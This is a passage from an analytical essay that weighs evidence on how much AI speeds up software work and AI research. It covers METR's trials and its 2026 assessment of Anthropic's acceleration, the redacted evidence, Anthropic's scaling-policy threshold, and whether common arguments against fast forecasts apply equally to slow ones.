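| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI slowed down the developers in the first trial, but they thought it was saving them about a fifth of their time. METR noted in a later survey report that they had overestimated its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

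By the second trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and in February 2026 METR concluded that the new data were unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, which removed the people who expected most from AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

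Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took, which could bias the result either way. The estimate may also overstate AI's benefit, because some developers chose different work to suit AI, and the time saved on that work may be less valuable. METR thinks the missing people and tasks matter most, and that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup.

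The first trial is good evidence that AI tools slowed some experienced programmers in early 2025, but poor evidence about systems from late 2026. The second suggests that the tools have become more useful, but it doesn't show by how much. Neither trial measured research inside an AI company.

### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and people who refuse to work without AI will still answer them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways by what factor AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

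AI can raise speed and value by different amounts because people use it for work they would not otherwise do. Suppose a researcher finishes a normal 40-hour week's work in 30 hours and spends the other ten building interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher worked three times as fast. If the charts are worth as much as ten hours of normal work, the value of the week's work rises by a quarter.

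Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Enthusiasts may also be over-represented in the sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

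Respondents estimated their gain in value as 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, METR's trial was finding a slowdown, though among different people. If respondents exaggerated all three numbers to a similar degree, the increase could still be real. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, so the trend is weaker evidence than two surveys taken a year apart would be.

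Anthropic's staff report far larger gains in informal Slack polls, where they vote with emoji reactions. By October 2026 they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain they had reported for the Mythos 5 model a few months earlier.

A multiple this large is very sensitive to small errors in judging time. A twelvefold gain means work takes 8% of the time it would take without AI, a saving of 92%. If the staff overestimated their saving by 40 percentage points, as the developers in the trial did, the true saving would be 52% and the gain only about twofold. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff made the same error.

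Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for claims about productivity gains. A fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff, working without AI, could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things doesn't meet this standard. The post described a gain that large as very unlikely when Anthropic's staff first reported it.

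A company can also speed up less than its employees do. If AI makes the slowest stage of a project four times as fast, the next-slowest stage then limits the project's speed. Researchers who prepare experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for computing power.

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed but found that the survey provided little evidence for this conclusion, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". Anthropic used the survey as evidence that AI was not yet doing too much of its research, so weak self-reports can undermine reassuring claims as well as alarming ones.

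### What the companies count

AI companies also count what their systems produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa concluded from this that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, the count rises without any gain in research productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

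Another approach is to measure how much of the work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index and reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation would plausibly be near by the end of that year.

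The share of work that AI leads does not show how much faster research goes, because it can grow quickly while research accelerates only a little, or stay low while research accelerates a lot. If people did as much as before and the work led by Claude were added on top, a share of 26% would mean 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times as much work. The gain would be smaller if Claude took over work that people would otherwise have done and they did nothing useful with the time saved. It would be larger if Claude also made people faster at the work they still led, and METR heard at Anthropic that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance.

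OpenAI's figures on research tasks also don't measure how much time agents save. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46% between March and October 2026, but Ramez Naam emphasised that the tasks they complete 80% of the time are only minutes long. Whether such agents save time depends on how long it takes to instruct them and check their work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take three hours by hand, spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 2.1 hours per task instead of three. If instructions and checking take two hours, the average rises to 3.6. Naam is right that agents this unreliable can't replace a researcher, but they could still speed up a researcher's work if instructions and checking are quick enough.

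### Inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, measured the pace of progress itself. Its main metric was an acceleration factor, which is the current rate of improvement in Anthropic's models divided by the rate in an earlier period.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) states that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It did get their benchmark scores, including those of three models that finished training between July and October, according to The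 Indian Express.

Before the assessment, METR thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Most of the team now think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, and some of the evidence for it is secret.

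The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other estimates of the acceleration vary considerably.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Zvi |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Infobae |
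| METR, main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1–2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | Bot Mutiny |

In September, Anthropic had not yet claimed a sustained doubling. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

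The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. Changing the assumptions about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made 13 months of progress in the past year, which is hardly an acceleration, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress.

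The estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models is also much lower. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would mean that part of the acceleration comes from errors in the earlier figures.

An acceleration factor can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Using an earlier rate 20% higher would lower the factor from 1.9 to about 1.6.

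A lasting change of pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 28.5, which is 1.9 times as much. Anthropic might have nearly doubled its pace, or it might have kept its old pace and gained an extra 13.5 points from one unusually good model. The index would rise by another 28.5 points next year in the first case, but by only 15 in the second. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. That inference depends on only a few models, all less than half a year old.

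AECI also mostly measures tasks whose answers a computer can check, and many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. METR warned that progress on other kinds of work may be slower than the index suggests. But it noted that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had increased further very recently. METR's estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

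### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Faster progress is evidence for a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up research. Brinsa describes one researcher who told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, even though they knew the company's work better than any outsider.

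The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of total progress. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one year, the increase is one year, and AI accounts for 0.8 years of that. Without AI, Anthropic would make 1.2 years of progress, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The next table shows the results for the other figures, including a case in which AI caused only half of the increase.

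| Overall acceleration | AI's effect if it caused 80% | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

AI speeds up Anthropic's progress in every cell, but the effect ranges from 10% faster to more than twice as fast. The smaller speedups are consistent with AI being a useful tool whose benefits soon level off, while the larger ones would require a very large increase in research labour.

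The staff's twelvefold estimate does little to narrow the range, since METR gave the Slack polls very little weight. METR said the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they were probably also consistent with much smaller and larger effects.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to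 AI are also missing.

Readers can partly check the AECI estimate, but they have to trust METR about the cause. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The evidence readers can't see is also inconclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

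METR's independence matters more when outsiders can't check its evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

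Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to state exactly. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

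Redactions alone are not evidence for either a fast or a slow forecast. A company would want to hide a valuable new method whether AI or people had found it, and would want to hide its bottlenecks whether they were serious or trivial.

Anthropic might also have wanted to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. But METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

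### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between the two versions matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a formal threshold for acceleration. Cotra summarises the threshold's two conditions as they stood from July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

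According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of the August risk report that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

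In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The two conclusions are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

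In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. The policy's wording supports her reading because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR's reference period, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been a slow one for Anthropic. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 20% faster than METR's reference rate, today's pace is only about 1.6 to 1.7 times that earlier pace. The second condition is also ambiguous about whether AI must cause all of the doubling or only most of it. This matters because, if METR's best guesses are right, progress has doubled, but AI's contribution alone would not have doubled it.

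Anthropic may have crossed its threshold, but METR's figures don't prove it. Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions have been met, and it also holds most of the evidence.

### How readers responded

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, mainly because a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. The inference is sound if AI caused the doubling, but it magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If the pace actually rose by a factor of 1.3 and AI caused half of the increase, AI may have sped up researchers only a little.

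Zvi had changed his own view only slightly and was surprised that others were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi took the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. METR did find the redacted evidence more informative than the public part, but it stressed how uncertain its interpretation was. Zvi repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR examine the full evidence.

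Brinsa, a consultant, was much more critical of how little the public could see. He accepted that METR had found an acceleration but emphasised that its evidence was strongest for tasks with clear answers. An AI that helps a laboratory run ten experiments quickly may still leave its researchers with no useful results, or with the harder problem of deciding what to try next. This is a good reason to doubt that a doubled benchmark pace means doubled progress towards superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is helping with research, since running more experiments is one way to find better methods.

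The assessment covers only Anthropic, and METR has not published a comparable analysis of unreleased models at OpenAI or Google. Other companies may be accelerating just as much without outsiders knowing. Or Anthropic may have been catching up by adopting methods its rivals already used, in which case its own rate of progress could double while the rate for the best models at any company rose much less.

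## Reasons for dismissing fast forecasts, and whether they cut both ways

Many people reject fast forecasts without looking at trends, models or measurements. They say that AI companies profit from hype, that earlier predictions about AI failed, or that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Some of these reasons would dismiss a slow forecast just as easily. The symmetry test checks for this by restating a reason as a general rule, applying it to both forecasts, and keeping only the part that still favors one over the other.

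Anyone who rejects a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 on the grounds that nobody can predict technology more than three years ahead must also reject a forecast that AI will still be below expert level in 2045, so this reason favours neither forecast. Checking whether a reason applies equally to slow forecasts only removes bad reasons. Someone could drop all of them and still have good grounds for thinking rapid capability gain improbable.

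### Who gains from the forecast

Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR has close ties to the AI industry, that Anthropic redacted METR's most useful evidence, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that companies promising extraordinary capabilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on how to govern those capabilities.

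The rule of distrusting forecasters who benefit when others believe them applies to sceptics too. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who accused some of those warning about AI of wanting regulation that would shut out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and could himself benefit from lighter regulation. Companies that sell AI as a safe, ordinary tool also have a reason to play down rapid capability gain.

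Some insiders argue against their apparent commercial interest. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and urged the industry to leave its default path. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, mentions that Jacob Coxon warned when he left Anthropic that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up his job suggests that Coxon was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Wang's motives are harder to judge, because an industry-wide slowdown could help any company that is behind its rivals.

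A conflict of interest matters when a claim rests on someone's word. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that the pace of progress has doubled if that is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the announcement should raise a 20% belief in the fast forecast to at most 27%. If the chances for an independent team are 90% and 15%, the ratio is 6, and its report could raise the same belief to 60%. A conflict of interest therefore weakens a company's testimony but doesn't make it evidence for a slow forecast.

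### Predictions that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Confident predictions of limits have failed as well, so a rule against believing any side that has been wrong before would exclude both sides. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to data on internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. By early 2025 about 92% of Americans used the internet, and the share was still rising. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of fast forecasts but distances himself from people who confidently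 predict that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is about to "hit a wall".

One asymmetry remains, because everyone who predicted human-level AI by a date now past was wrong, and everyone who said "not yet" was right. But the "not yet" record is easy to achieve. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi describes a security guard who learns to dismiss every noise as the wind because hardly anyone robs his building. If he hears one noise a night and a robbery happens once in ten years, he is right on 3,649 nights out of 3,650. Yet he would say "wind" whether or not there was a robber, so his answer is no evidence that the building is safe.

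The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, and that otherwise harm begins at one of ten increasing doses, all equally likely. The first dose then has a 5% chance of causing harm. After five safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless at every dose rises to 67%, but the chance that the sixth dose causes harm also rises, to 6.7%. Past false alarms about AI can likewise make the sceptic more likely to be right without making the next step any safer.

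People sometimes prevent a predicted disaster, so its absence doesn't always mean the forecast was bad. ITWeb cites the Y2K scare as apocalyptic talk about a repairable problem, but acknowledges that the repairs took substantial work. Without them, the predictions might have been more accurate.

A forecaster's own record is better evidence of their reliability than the record of everyone on the same side. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its errors: American limits on chip exports came about two years earlier than he had written, AI's first victory over humans at the game Diplomacy came about three years earlier (both happened in 2022), and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted never came. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades,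 nevertheless called his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They thought his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong. This mixed record is a reason to trust Kokotajlo more about what AI will be able to do than about how society will respond.

### Speculation without proof

One reason given for dismissing fast forecasts is that nobody can prove superintelligence will arrive by 2030. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument about AI risk. He argued that nobody foresaw the consequences of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that society should go ahead anyway. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Cowen was writing about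 the risk of human extinction, but Alexander notes that people had used the same reasoning for years about when advanced AI would arrive.

If we assume that unproven events won't happen, we have to reject slow forecasts too, because nobody can prove that AI will take until 2050 or that current trends will stop. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence either way.

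A subtler version treats rapid gain as one possibility among a hundred, and so gives it about 1%. Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten that the possibilities on such a list are not equally likely, and that anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. He suggests giving 50% to a statement about which one knows nothing. But ignorance alone doesn't justify that figure either, because nobody can consistently give 50% each to AGI first arriving in 2027, in 2028 and in 2029, which would total 150%.

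Fisher and Severini make a better version of the objection. They argue that anyone who expects AGI soon has to defend several claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that historical patterns persist over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 already accepts that a machine can have general intelligence, so the two forecasts differ in their claims about pace. People who call early AGI inevitable also have much more to defend than someone who gives it a 30% chance.

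### Religion and science fiction

Critics have long accused the inventor Ray Kurzweil of religious thinking. He predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the 2040s and calls this humanity's destiny. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present a god-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe. Sinha argues that mythological language about AI misdirects public concern and hinders good regulation.

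Reasons for dismissing fast forecasts are often claims about why people believe them. Such claims don't show how fast AI will improve, and similar ones can be made about people who dismiss the forecasts. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his own pessimism to being "mildly depressed", according to Fisher and Severini. Machines that remain obedient servants are also common in science fiction.

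Some criticism of Kurzweil does concern his argument. He traces one law of accelerating progress from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to microchips, which makes the law very hard to test. That is a good objection to his law, but not to forecasts based on time horizons or research speed, which people can measure. Fisher and Severini also suspect that Kurzweil's movement influenced many respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey. If so, the survey and the movement's forecasts are not independent evidence.

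### Most experts disagree

Some sceptics appeal to majority opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people could call their view sceptical only inside the "Silicon Valley bubble", and that their expectations about AI's effect on labour are already near the aggressive end of the range among economists.

However, most experts would disagree with almost any specific forecast. Surveys and panels suggest that a majority would reject a forecast of AGI in 2027, and probably also a forecast of no AGI this century. The choice of experts also matters, because economists know more than AI researchers about how firms adopt technology, but less about whether a model can design experiments.

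Both sides could cite experts at different times. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited a warning about extinction as the view of the scientists who had built AI. Fisher and Severini criticise Guterres for presenting a divided field as united.

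Disagreement among informed people is still a reason for everyone to be less certain. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander leaves some probability for AGI after 2045, partly because smart people such as Narayanan and Kapoor take that possibility seriously. Opinions can also change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After three months of debate and watching AI's progress, he expected it by 2030.

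### Nothing like it has happened before

Williams begins his case for scepticism with the principle that crazy things rarely happen. Superintelligence within a few years would bring the largest and fastest transformation in history, so he starts from a low probability.

AI that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical job by 2050 would also be unprecedented, so the rule counts against many slow forecasts too. It counts more heavily against fast forecasts because they predict an unprecedented pace as well as an unprecedented result.

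How much more evidence a fast forecast needs depends on what one compares AI with. Electricity and the internet took decades to change daily life. But economic growth has sped up dramatically before. Farming societies took many centuries to double their total output, while a world economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Someone in 1700 could have correctly said that no economy had ever sustained such growth, but would have been wrong to conclude that none ever would.

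Alexander calls arguing over such comparisons "reference class tennis", and gives extinction risk as an example in Astral Codex Ten. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. The choice of comparison therefore needs its own justification.

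Even the history of growth gives fast forecasts only limited support, because it shows that large accelerations are possible but rare. If farming and industry were the two great accelerations of the past 10,000 years, the rate is two in a thousand decades, or 0.2% per decade. The gaps between accelerations may be shrinking, but progress can also get harder. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

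### Departures from trend and detailed stories

Rarity matters because it sets the starting probability. Evidence that raises one person's estimate from 20% to 50% would raise another's from 2% to only about 8%, so two people can agree on how strong METR's evidence is and still reach different conclusions. The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is right in this respect.

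Slow forecasts can also depart from a trend. Rapid capability gain would break with the past century of economic growth, but a slow forecast may require time horizons to stop growing exponentially. Anyone who expects a trend to break should give a reason. Williams accepts this on capabilities. He says, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have independently verified it. Such a result would be better evidence that AI can do research than that research will accelerate itself.

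Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives the kind of reason a sceptic needs. He estimates that AI's feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the loop's strength at 0.6, which would need to be only 1.7 times as large for the loop to sustain itself.

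Detail also lowers a forecast's probability, even though it can make the forecast seem more convincing. If the four claims in a fast forecast are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Adding a fifth independent claim with the same chance, that governments don't stop the process, lowers the total to 33%.

But the claims may not be independent. If the first has an 80% chance of coming true, and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the chance that all five come true is about 65%. If all five always come true or fail together, that chance is 80%. Dependence can also lower it, for example if AI's success at research makes governments more likely to stop AI development.

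Other routes may also lead to the same result, such as more computing power without much feedback. If two other routes each have a 15% chance and all three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. The objection is therefore strong against a month-by-month scenario like *AI 2027*, but weaker against the general claim that superintelligence will arrive soon, which could be true even if almost every detail of the scenario is wrong.

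Slow forecasts also require many things to go a certain way. If the chance of rapid gain is 5% in each year before it happens, the probability of twenty years without it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Someone who is confident of twenty years without rapid gain must believe that the yearly chance is much lower.

### A rival forecast: AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make their own slow forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society and the economy over decades, and describe this as their median outcome without giving probabilities. They expect AI to keep improving, and describe a future with far more advanced AI than existed in 2025.

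They argue that a new capability reaches the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, give the example of language models. Companies used them to make code editors, and individuals then used the editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a better model removes few of them. For example, air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

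AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay and quotes much of its evidence. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely expand practice on real roads as quickly. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies won't let AI developers speed up without limit. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

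Narayanan and Kapoor also question what superintelligence would mean. They think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people gain power from their tools, including AI. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They therefore recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, over drastic restrictions.

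The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The studies seem to count different kinds of use, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

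A more important reply is that an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated, skilled with AI and quick to use their newest models. Slow adoption in hospitals, for example, doesn't delay experiments at Anthropic. This answers most of the slow-adoption argument against rapid capability gain, but it doesn't rebut the forecast that the economy will change slowly. Both sides could be partly right, with AI far beyond human experts in 2030 and most workplaces much as they were in 2025. Alexander expects something similar. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a median of four years between AGI and AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, which is shorter than his median for widespread adoption.

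Besides their argument about adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI research is nowhere near self-improvement, that researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas, and that AI's role in research will grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that the growth will be gradual but expects it to be very steep. It also doubts that learning from the real world must be slow, since teenagers learn to drive with a few months of irregular practice.

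In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because the thesis is about AI's effects on society. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, so evidence about research speed should matter to them. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's strong results on ordinary forecasting questions are some evidence against the forecasting prediction, although a trained team with good tools is harder to beat than a single person.

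### Probability and the cost of being wrong

The consequences of an event don't make it more or less probable. Superintelligence isn't more likely because it would be dangerous, or less likely because preparing for it would be expensive. The consequences of being wrong matter when deciding what to do.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if rapid capability gain happened. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of rapid gain is above 5%. A government that puts that probability at 10% should buy it, even though it expects a 90% chance of not needing it. *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0* criticises people who think a slow takeoff is more likely and therefore spend almost no effort planning for an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to military planning, in which officials prepare for a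 conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Precautions can be harmful too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Acting on a forecast can also change what happens. Fisher and Severini warn that governments and companies that believe AGI is inevitable may race to build it, helping to make the forecast come true.

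### Advocates under the same test

Advocates of fast forecasts also use arguments that can be turned against them. Saying that sceptics are in denial, or can't understand exponential growth, may explain why they reject a fast forecast, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. If wishful thinking discredits people who hope for a normal future, it also discredits people who hope that superintelligence will cure diseases or make them rich.

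Another mistake is to count every result as confirmation. An advocate might take an impressive new model as a sign of acceleration, a disappointing one as a sign that companies are hiding their best work, and a redacted report as a sign of a finding too important to publish. Sceptics can do the same by attributing every success to a flaw in the benchmark and every failure to a fundamental limit. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out on how fast AI is spreading.

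One remedy is to decide in advance how much each possible result would change one's estimate. If an impressive model would raise the estimate, a disappointing one should lower it, and by more if an impressive model was expected.

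## Observations that would confirm or refute a fast forecast

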